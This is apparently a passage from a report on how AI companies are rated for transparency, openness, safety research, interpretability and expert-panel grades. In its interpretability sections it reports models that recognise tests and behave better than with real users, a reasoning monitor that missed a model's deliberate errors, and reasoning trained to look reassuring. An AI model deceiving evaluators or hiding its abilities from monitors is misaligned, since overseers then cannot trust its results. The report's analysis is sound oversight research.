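The nine companies' scores moved in different directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The eight companies other than Mistral fell by only one or two points on average. Mistral's score fell partly because it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and partly because the researchers scored a closed model, Mistral Medium 3, although the company still releases open ones.

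Questions that stayed much the same provide better evidence of growing secrecy. On these, some companies disclosed less than before, which stricter scoring can't explain. In 2024, OpenAI disclosed that Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it did not name a supplier. AI21 Labs had put its training data at 1.2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) but gave no figure for its next model. Meta had disclosed both the type and the number of chips it used, but later disclosed only the type. It also released no technical report for Llama 4.

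Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% of those it contacted in 2025. So several large developers did become less transparent, but the change was much smaller than the 17-point fall.

### Transparency or effort?

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54. Companies whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25.

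One likely reason is that employees can publish facts that outsiders can't find. This matters most for what went into a model. On 59% of the indicators about those inputs, only companies that had written their own reports got a point, compared with 17% of indicators about the model itself and 22% of those about its use.

The companies that declined to write a report may also be more secretive. To test this, Wan and colleagues picked six indicators that depend on something a company has already made public, such as its terms of use or downloadable weights. Writing a report shouldn't help with these. Companies that had written one averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. This suggests that the second group does disclose less, but the gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, where the first group's average was more than double the second's. Both secrecy and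 the lack of a report seem to contribute to the gap in total scores, but six indicators are too few to show precisely how much each contributes.

A company's customers also affect its score. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products and so have reason to ask about it. Without those three, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 36.5. Anthropic let the researchers write its report but discussed its scores with them extensively, and it outscored Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all wrote their own. Wan and colleagues suspect that these five large companies ranked in the middle because they want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one.

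The effect of effort is easier to see in the earlier editions. For the first, in 2023, the researchers did all the searching, and the average score was 37. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators six months later, but companies submitted reports, and the average rose to 58. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and for AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, this information accounted for roughly half their points. Some of it was substantial, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model, while some consisted of a statement that the company had used no human labour to create its data.

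The index increases transparency as well as measuring it. When IBM publishes its electricity use, the public gets a figure it didn't have before, whatever IBM's reason for publishing it. But the gains may not last, because each edition covers a new flagship model and a company can decline to answer the next time, as AI21 Labs did with its energy use.

Effort is more of a problem for someone comparing two companies, because a zero can mean that a company refused to answer, that nobody had time or that the researchers didn't find the right page. The published reports sometimes show which. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 indicators to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 30, and in some cases gave a specific reason. For example, it said exact figures on computing power could help competitors work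 out its methods. These are deliberate refusals, so more effort on the paperwork would not have changed the score.

Companies share some information with governments or business partners but not the public, and the index gives no credit for it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which followed 13 organisations, warns that developers increasingly share information privately while their public reporting remains uneven. A company could therefore lose points on the index even while becoming more open with regulators.

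### False claims of openness

Critics use the term "open-washing" for claims that a product is more open than it is. The label "open" has commercial appeal and can have legal value, because the European Union's AI Act treats open-source systems differently from others.

In 2025, Proton, a European company known for private email, launched an AI assistant called Lumo and advertised its code as "fully open source". Dingemanse (2025) reported that a comparison table on Proton's website had a tick for Lumo in a row about releasing source code. Elsewhere, the company said that Lumo was based on open-source language models, without naming them. The word "code" may cause some of the confusion in cases like this, because a company can publish an app's code without publishing anything about the model that writes the answers. A tick in a table doesn't show whether the company has published both or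 only the app's code.

DeepSeek's claim was better supported, since users can download its R1 model. But Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) judged the release to be "at best 'open weights', not open source", because DeepSeek had kept its training data and crucial parts of the training process private. In a forum post titled *DeepSeek-R1*, the same team added that the models were more open than some well-known rivals but too closed for serious auditing.

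These verdicts come from a research group that has tried to replace the word "open" with something more exact. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) say they launched their first index in July 2023, when no other index in the world rated the openness of chatbot-style models. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse divided openness into 14 dimensions and surveyed more than 45 systems. Many systems labeled "open source" offered open weights at best.

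Their work grew into the European Open Source AI Index, hosted by Radboud University in the Netherlands. Its dimensions fall into three groups: availability, which covers the weights, training data and code; documentation, which includes scientific papers and model cards; and access, which includes the licence. The editors' guidelines call for links to evidence with each judgement, so readers can check it.

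### Where the models rank

The August 2026 list ranks 123 entries by openness. The top four are YuLan, Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo, all from academic or non-profit research groups. Alibaba's Qwen is 118th, xAI's Grok 2 is 122nd and Lumo is last. The list gives no scores and some neighbouring models are probably tied, so differences of a few places mean little.

DeepSeek R1 and IBM's Granite rank close together on openness, at 66th and 71st, but their companies are 63 points apart on Stanford's transparency index. The current Granite entry is Granite 4.0, which is newer than the model Stanford scored. That model, Granite 3.3, was on the July 2025 list and also ranked below DeepSeek R1.

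The entries for the two models show why. Both have downloadable weights. DeepSeek has not documented its training data, and the European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* page notes that its public repository contains no code. Granite 4.0 has a standard open-source licence, but the index's *Granite* page lists a mix of available and internal datasets and no training code. IBM's disclosures about its costs, staff and customers don't count towards openness, because they don't give anyone access to more of the model.

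The list also shows why it is awkward to rate a whole company's openness. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed, but its speech-recognition model, Whisper, is 20th and its GPT OSS language model is 61st, ahead of both DeepSeek R1 and Granite. Meta's entries range from 16th to 117th. A table that rates OpenAI "low" and Meta "high" probably reflects each company's best-known model.

Rankings like this one can go out of date. In December 2025, the DeepSeek R1 entry still listed no peer-reviewed paper, although Stanford's researchers had used the company's *Nature* article in their report. Positions can also change when the editors update the model that represents a family. Qwen was 54th of 99 in July 2025, when its entry listed a specific base model. The 2026 entry lists the base model as "unspecified", which may account for part of Qwen's fall.

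### Classes, gradients and scores

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes three other ways to classify openness: a choice between open and closed, a gradient, and a score. One gradient has six levels of access, from fully closed, through staged release and online services, to downloadable and fully open. It is easy to use, but because it ranks models on a single scale, a model with public data and private weights has no obvious place on it.

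The Model Openness Framework sorts models into classes by which components their developers release. Developers classify their own models, but outsiders can check a classification by looking for the components the developer says it has released.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, scores a model's availability and transparency separately and combines the scores into an Openness Index. When the index launched in December 2025, OLMo led with 89 out of 100, and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67. The transparency score covers how the developer made the model, including its training data, but not the wider company practices that Stanford examines.

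Some of the point values are debatable. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* gives a model with open weights 3 points for access and a closed model available through an ordinary API 2. The closed model gets two-thirds of the credit even though its users can't run it themselves or inspect its weights. The licence earns up to 3 more points. Someone who sees only the total can't tell whether a model lost points for a restrictive licence or for secret training data, and a business that wants to adapt the model may care only about the licence.

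## Research priorities and the two meanings of interpretability

A company that prioritizes safety research assigns it researchers and computing power that could have gone into its next product, or lets a safety finding delay a launch. Companies make most of these choices in private, so outsiders tend to judge them by what is easy to see, such as what they say about themselves and how much they publish.

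### Mission statements

In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, Anthropic described its "origin as a safety research lab". OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Both are public benefit corporations, whose charters commit them to a public purpose as well as to profit, so their missions have some legal weight.

But both missions include building advanced AI, so a company could spend nearly all its money making its models more capable and still say it was pursuing its mission. The institute's report gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and calls it arguably "the leading driver of the superintelligence race" (superintelligence is AI far more capable than people). Anthropic's stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", is broad enough to fit both descriptions. A mission statement would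 be better evidence of priorities if it ruled something out, such as releasing a model before a particular safety problem was solved.

### Counting papers

The most recent count of safety papers by company is also in the Future of Life Institute's index. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025. The institute extended it to the end of May 2026 and added five companies he had not covered: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai.

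| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The list includes work that is "plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse". (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) It covers interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, and research on supervising models that are hard for people to check. It leaves out system cards, research on making models more capable, and papers on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

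Anthropic's lead comes entirely from 2025. In the other years combined, Google DeepMind published 31 papers and Anthropic 26. A different person also took over the list during 2025, and two people could disagree about which papers are "plausibly helpful." That could explain the gap between Anthropic's 46 papers and Google DeepMind's 40, but the gap between Anthropic's 46 and Meta's 9 is too large to explain this way.

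A wider definition of safety produces much higher paper counts. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found 383 papers on "safety and reliability" from January 2020 to March 2025 with at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. Their category covers any research that reduces harm from AI or makes models more dependable, before or after release. They used an OpenAI model to help decide which papers qualified.

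This definition includes some ordinary product work. For example, Google DeepMind published a lot of research on privacy and security, which Strauss and colleagues think reflects its commercial interest in running AI securely for cloud customers. Such research can protect people, but a company would have reason to do it even if it didn't prioritize safety.

Papers often have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited the company with half the paper. Counted this way, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of those from six leading American universities.

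Ranking companies by the share of their research that concerns safety can give very different results from ranking them by their number of safety papers. Strauss and colleagues, who divided credit for each paper among its authors, attributed 969 generative AI papers of all kinds to Google DeepMind (including the rest of Google), 64 to OpenAI and 62 to Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have similar totals on the Future of Life Institute's list, so safety must be a far smaller part of what Google DeepMind publishes. The two datasets cover different years and follow different rules, but the gap is too wide for those differences to reverse the result. This doesn't show that Google DeepMind cares less about safety, because a large company with many research interests can employ more safety researchers than a small one and still have a lower share.

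Shares also depend on what companies keep secret. A company that publishes its safety research but hides the methods behind its best models will look more devoted to safety than it is. Secrecy can also make a company look less devoted to safety, since a company that finds its product harming users has legal and commercial reasons not to publish the finding. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they mention reports that the company may be holding work back from competitors. Google DeepMind's falling count on the institute's list could therefore mean less safety research or just less publishing.

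Some researchers also count citations, to avoid treating a minor paper as equal to a major one. Citation totals can depend heavily on a single paper. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with 17,709 citations for its generative AI research but acknowledge that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000. Including it would have raised the total by almost three-quarters.

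These totals don't show which dangers a company studies. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and hallucinations. Only 4% of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. After dividing credit for each paper among its authors, they counted six company papers on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. They found none on users becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them, although families had already sued over such cases. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher. Still, a company could top the institute's list, which concentrates on extreme risks, while publishing almost nothing about the harms its current users face.

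### How many people work on safety

Staff numbers would reflect research that companies don't publish. The Future of Life Institute's survey asked companies to name their technical safety research teams and say whether each worked on the safety of current products or on longer-term research. It also asked for the approximate number of full-time technical staff, with each person counted once.

| Company | Teams named | Number of staff |
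|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eight subteams and projects, including preparedness, mechanistic interpretability and alignment evaluations | Not given |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | Not given |
| Meta | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | Not given |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | 10+ |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | No answer |

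Z.ai, which has the lowest overall grade of the five companies, was the only one to give a number. Its Safety Center works on the safety of current products, for instance by preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers that screen for harmful content. That explains how Z.ai can have more than ten people working on safety but no papers on the institute's list. Someone could correctly rate its safety research "none" or "some," depending on how they define safety research.

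The lists of teams don't show which company has the most researchers. OpenAI named more groups than Anthropic, but a company can divide twenty people into eight groups or put two hundred in one. Lists also go out of date. OpenAI listed preparedness first in its answer, months before the disputed report that it had disbanded that team.

Even complete numbers would need careful interpretation. Fifty safety researchers would be a large commitment at a company with 200 technical staff and a small one at a company with 5,000. Companies would also have to agree on whom to count. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more closely makes it safer in some ways but also easier to sell, so one company might count that engineer as a safety researcher and another might not.

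### OpenAI's promise of 20%

How an AI company uses its computing power is a better test of its priorities than what it names its teams, because AI companies rarely have enough computing power. Chips running a safety experiment can't train the next product at the same time. In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise about how it would use its chips.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

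In May 2024, less than a year after the team formed, Sutskever and Leike left. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved the remaining members to other jobs. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to the computing power it was promised, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work.

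According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI gave the team far less in its regular budget, which the company revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned this team down. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

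The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. All spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Sources who had worked closely with the team may have sympathised with it, but they agree on the main point, and their accounts fit what Leike said under his own name.

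The promise was hard to measure. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the computing power arriving in the last year. The 20% reading gives a total four times as large as the 5% reading. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of it at the end, a small allocation in the first year would not have broken the promise, though the team could not receive the rest once it was disbanded.

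The words "secured to date" also tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every year and it gives a team 5% of the original amount annually. The team would get 5% of the total in the first year but only about 0.6% in the fourth. A table that recorded "20% of compute for safety" would be wrong even if the company had kept its promise.

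It is also unclear which teams were supposed to get the computing power. OpenAI promised it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so the company could argue that other teams' work should count towards the 20%. OpenAI published no total to test this against. The reporting is strong evidence that the company did not give its main safety team the priority it had advertised, but weaker evidence of how much computing power OpenAI devoted to alignment overall.

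OpenAI's newer commitments have a similar problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "technical solutions to AI resilience". It plans to invest at least $1 billion of this in the year from March 2026, with resilience as a core focus. OpenAI didn't specify in its survey answer how the money will be split, so the $25 billion can't count as a safety budget. By contrast, OpenAI's $7.5 million for an independent alignment research fund set up by the British government's AI Security Institute has a clear purpose.

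The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index includes two indicators that could make such promises easier to check. A company can earn one point for disclosing how it divides computing power among the teams that build and release its model, and another for disclosing how it organises the employees who do that work. A company could earn both points while giving its safety team few resources. The disclosures might also omit a long-term research group, because it doesn't help to build or release the model. Wan and colleagues found that the computing power used in training is among the subjects companies disclose least about.

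### Who can delay a release?

Safety researchers can have plenty of chips and still have no influence over what their company releases, so the power to delay a release is a stronger test of priority than a budget. Companies used to make fairly clear promises about when they would stop, but the Future of Life Institute's record of changes to those promises shows how much companies have loosened them.

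| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause or delay whenever its safety measures fell behind its models | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold | No commitment to pause |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical level and don't release at the high level | Continue in both cases, with safeguards |
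| OpenAI | Release only models whose remaining risk it rated medium or lower | Halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but possibly relax requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |

Anthropic justifies its change by arguing that the danger depends on what every developer does, so pausing alone could be counterproductive if less careful companies carried on. That may be correct, but the change makes the promise much harder to use as a test, because outsiders can check whether a company paused but can't easily check whether it believed it was ahead.

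Someone must also have the authority to stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Future of Life Institute panelists noted that Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases and that xAI's doesn't specify who decides. At these companies, a safety team that found a serious problem would have to persuade executives with a commercial interest in the release to stop it.

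A delay is better evidence than a promise because the company gives up time and money. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to pause some of its work on GPT-6 Astra counts in its favour for that reason, although other work on the model continued. But a delay counts only if the company chose it. Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline within days of its June 2026 release because the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, so the suspension is not evidence of how much influence Anthropic's safety staff have.

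The absence of delays is harder to interpret. Safety researchers may have fixed every serious problem early, or executives may have overruled them in private. A company could help outsiders tell which happened by publishing how often its safety staff asked for a delay and how often they got one.

### A company that studies models, or a model people can explain

Interpretability ratings have the same gap between effort and result. A high rating can mean that a company does a lot of interpretability research or that people can explain what its product does. A hospital choosing a chatbot to help with diagnosis mostly needs a product that people can explain, but the evidence behind the rating usually concerns research.

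Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have researchers working on interpretability. The Future of Life Institute counts their interpretability papers together with other safety research, so its total of 46 papers for Anthropic isn't enough to rate the company's interpretability work alone.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers of calculation. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or an intention. If strengthening or suppressing a pattern changes the model's behaviour, they have evidence that the pattern helps to cause that behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability goes furthest, by trying to work out the steps the model takes to reach an answer. Researchers can understand several patterns well and still be unable to explain most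 of what the model does.

Leading researchers don't claim to have explained their products. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal in 2025 of having tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems". Detecting problems is much easier than explaining any answer a customer might ask about.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered its ambitions, moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means judging methods by their performance on measurable tasks. The team pointed to real successes, such as getting models to reveal secret goals, but the Future of Life Institute summarises these as the product of a "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". A high rating for Google DeepMind's research could be fair in a comparison table,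 but a high rating for Gemini's explainability would go beyond what the company's own specialists say.

Outsiders' ability to inspect a model is a separate issue. The survey asked companies about the deepest access they had given outside testers before release. The highest level on the form was direct access to a model's activations or weights, and no company reported granting it. OpenAI and Meta said they had provided versions of their models without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and Google DeepMind said it had turned off some safety filters. These changes help testers find dangerous abilities but don't let them examine the model's internals.

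By contrast, anyone can examine the inside of DeepSeek's models. The company publishes their weights and, according to the Future of Life Institute, copies saved at intermediate stages of training, which let researchers study how a model changes as it learns. Publishing these doesn't explain how the models work, and DeepSeek has no papers on the institute's list of safety research. Yet independent interpretability researchers can do more with its models than with Claude or GPT.

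Many products also show users some of the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. A model writes this reasoning in much the same way as it writes its answer, so the reasoning can look like an explanation but may leave out what produced the answer. Companies earn a point on the transparency index for making the chain of thought available to users. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected to companies presenting it as a view of the model's genuine thinking.

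The survey asked whether companies agreed that models should reason in ways people can understand. Z.ai endorsed the principle and OpenAI did not, although OpenAI has a team for interpreting chains of thought and Z.ai has no safety papers on the institute's list. OpenAI did agree that developers should be careful about training that might teach models to hide their reasoning. Endorsing the principle required nothing of Z.ai, so the endorsement is poor evidence that its models are easier to understand.

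### What this research adds before a release

A model that behaves well in a safety test may be safe, or it may have recognised the test and behaved better than it would with real users. Interpretability can help researchers tell which. They can look for the activations that represent awareness of being tested, suppress them and run the test again. If the model starts to misbehave, the original result was misleading. Google DeepMind's team considers suppressing this awareness one of the field's successes.

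A good result from the repeated test is reassuring but not conclusive. The researchers may have suppressed only one of several patterns by which the model recognises tests. They may also have changed other behaviour, because one pattern can affect several kinds of behaviour. The test still covers only the situations that someone thought to include.

In its assessment of Astra, OpenAI tested whether a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning could catch its deliberate errors. Reading this reasoning is easier than studying activations but gives a less direct view of how the model works. The monitor missed most of the errors, so OpenAI learned that a safeguard that had worked on one model was much less reliable on the next. The experiment could not show whether Astra ever hides its abilities without being told to.

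Training can also damage this kind of evidence. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write reassuring reasoning while behaving as before. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models it later released. It corrected the training process and found "no clear evidence" that the models had become harder to monitor. That is weaker than showing that they had not, especially since OpenAI would have to rely partly on monitoring to check.

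### "Detection is not prevention"

The Future of Life Institute presents "detection is not prevention" as a criticism of the main approaches to AI safety, including interpretability. In its more detailed account, the institute attributes the argument to one of the panel's seven reviewers, who objected to interpretability as a company's *primary* safety strategy. Finding a dangerous tendency doesn't remove it, and a method that finds "most" problems, which is what Amodei hopes for, will miss some. The reviewer also argued that studying the inside of a model leaves out the circumstances in which people use it.

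Researchers have partly answered this objection by treating interpretability as one safeguard among several. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team proposed two lines of defence, one that changes how the model behaves and another that limits the damage if it misbehaves anyway. Sam Bowman of Anthropic argued for continuous testing with overlapping safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. Both proposals accepted that a single method would miss things before the reviewer raised the point. The reviewer's objection to catching only most problems would be much more damaging to a company that relied on interpretability alone.

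Detection can also lead to prevention. A company that finds a hidden goal in a model can retrain it, restrict what it can do or cancel its release. Interpretability researchers can sometimes intervene directly by suppressing the activations behind a behaviour. Prevention still depends on the company acting on these findings, so even an excellent interpretability team may prevent very little at a company that never delays a release.

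The objection about circumstances is harder to answer. Strauss and colleagues noted that in 2025 Anthropic announced interpretability work to find risks inside models and also reported that criminals and political influence operations were already misusing Claude. They argued that the company had not invested enough in research on safeguards for models in use. Looking inside a model might help detect some misuse, but a fraudster and an honest recruiter can ask for the same polite email. To tell them apart, a company may need to know who is asking and what happens to the email afterwards.

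## How expert panels grade companies, and whether graders agree

Research papers, budgets and delayed releases each give only partial evidence about a company. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to consider many kinds of evidence together and give each company a letter grade. Journalists and policymakers tend to see only the final grades, which depend on choices about rounding and weighting as well as on the evidence.

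### From a file of evidence to a grade

The institute chose 37 indicators for its summer 2026 edition and sorted them into six domains. It kept 35 from the previous edition and added two, on serious safety incidents and military use.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, and how far outsiders take part in them |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark results, safeguards, incidents and military work |
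| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's policy identifies, measures, reduces and governs risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosures, voluntary pledges and positions on regulation |

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own documents but also from news reports, benchmark results and answers to the institute's survey. They followed the same search rules for every company and arranged the evidence in one grading sheet per domain. The sheets also describe Chinese regulation and list relevant European and American rules, because a Chinese company may publish less about its practices for reasons that have little to do with safety. Reviewers could use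 this material as background, but it didn't prescribe a grade.

Seven reviewers volunteered. Six are academics who work on machine learning or AI governance, and the seventh runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains close to their expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so reviewers decided which mattered most. It asked them to grade against an absolute standard, so even the best of the nine companies could fail.

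The institute then turned the letters into numbers. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Two rounds of averaging follow:

domain score = sum of the reviewers' grades ÷ number of reviewers

overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

The second formula does set weights, because it counts every domain equally even though some have far more indicators than others. If a reviewer treats all the indicators in a domain alike, each of the four on existential safety makes up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing makes up 1/60. A company therefore gains two and a half times as much from improving its plan for controlling advanced AI as from an equal improvement in, say, publishing its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models.

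The panel's comments show how reviewers used their freedom within domains. Of the four companies with no published safety framework, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F for frameworks, but Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. Another panel might have given all four an F because there was no framework to grade.

Reviewers also had evidence on the military work of all nine companies, yet according to the institute they explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. They criticised its "questionable military engagements", while acknowledging that it refuses some uses. According to the same report, xAI has committed to deploying military AI "without ideological constraints". Reviewers may have considered this without mentioning it, since xAI got an F for current harms and Anthropic a B-. But readers can't tell whether the panel applied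 the new indicator evenly.

### The same scores, different letters

Rounding affects most of the overall grades. The institute rounds each score down to a letter grade, so a company needs at least 2.7 for a B-. The last column shows the letter each company would get if the institute rounded to the nearest grade.

| Company | Overall score | Published letter | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
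| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the nine companies would move up a step. Anthropic would get a B-, and only Mistral would fail.

Rounding down is legitimate, since a pass mark is usually a minimum score. But it makes the published grades harsher than the reviewers' own. If six reviewers gave a company a B- and the seventh gave it a C+, the average would be 2.64 and the published grade would be a C+.

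The choice of rounding also affects the headlines. One of the institute's main findings is that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) repeated it. With ordinary rounding, only the European company would have failed. Axios also reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, although their scores differ by 0.27, almost a full step on the scale. OpenAI's score is 0.02 below the boundary for a C+, and the institute's own report gives it a C in the table but a C+ in the text.

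Rounding scores to letter grades can reverse the order of two companies. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud overall, but the two have the same letters in five domains, and in governance Alibaba has a D- and Z.ai an F. Averaging the letters gives Alibaba 0.68 and Z.ai 0.57. The official scores are higher for both and put Z.ai ahead by 0.01, because they include the fractions that rounding removes. An F covers every average from 0 to just under 0.7, so Z.ai could have earned substantial credit in its three F domains that its letters don't show.

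### What one reviewer can change

The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba is also tiny compared with ordinary differences of opinion among reviewers. The institute doesn't say how many reviewers graded each domain, but suppose five did. Each company's overall score would then be an average of 30 grades, five in each of six domains. If one reviewer raised one grade by a third of a letter, such as from a C to a C+, the domain score would rise by 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06 and the overall score by 0.06 ÷ 6 = 0.01, which equals the gap between the two companies.

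The bottom of the scale is more sensitive, because the step from F to D- is worth 0.7 instead of 0.3 or 0.4. If one reviewer made that change in one domain, a company's overall score would rise by about 0.023. Reviewers had reasons to differ over which of these grades to give. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported mistreatment of whistleblowers there. The evidence doesn't settle whether to treat that silence as a failure, which would mean an F, or as a small point in a company's favour, which might mean a D-.

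The order at the top is much harder to change. OpenAI would need an extra third of a letter on roughly all 30 of its grades to catch Anthropic. Changing the domain weights would rarely close the gap either, because Anthropic's letter matches or beats OpenAI's in all six domains. OpenAI's letters also match or beat Google DeepMind's in every domain, and Google DeepMind's beat Meta's.

The ranking of the companies below Google DeepMind depends on which domains someone cares about. Z.ai and Alibaba both have a C- for current harms, well above Meta's D-. xAI has a better grade than either Chinese company for its safety framework but a worse one for current harms. A buyer worried about harmful answers could reasonably rank these companies differently from a regulator reading safety policies.

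### What the panel could not check

The institute acknowledges that it has to take companies' official reports and survey answers on trust, and calls this a significant limitation given what is at stake. Companies also decide what to disclose, so reviewers often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. The index omits some important practices. For example, it has no indicator for spending on protecting models' weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

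The current harms domain depends less on what companies say about themselves, but it also has gaps. Benchmarks don't measure everything that goes wrong when people use a model. The institute lists self-harm and damage to education and the environment among the harms that are hard to compare across companies. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

Readers can't tell from the published report how reliable the grades are, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A domain score of 2.0 could mean that the reviewers all agreed on a C, or that they split evenly between A and F. Confidentiality may help reviewers grade frankly, but the institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

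Comparing editions doesn't show how consistently the panel grades, because the companies released new models and revised their policies between December 2025 and July 2026. The institute also added two indicators and a new panel member. xAI's fall from a D to an F reflects the combined effect of these changes. To measure the panel's consistency, the institute could ask some reviewers to grade an old file again without telling them the earlier result.

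### A score for promises alone

By contrast, SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, assesses a single kind of document, breaks the assessment into many small questions and publishes the reasoning behind each answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, drawing on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

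One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area of danger. A company could express this as a number of deaths from a biological weapon, the economic damage from a cyberattack, or a scenario described in words. The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A framework that omits the subject gets 0%, and one that covers it partially, with few details, gets 25%. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept.

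Each of the four dimensions counts for a quarter of the total score, and the criteria within a dimension have different weights. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion.

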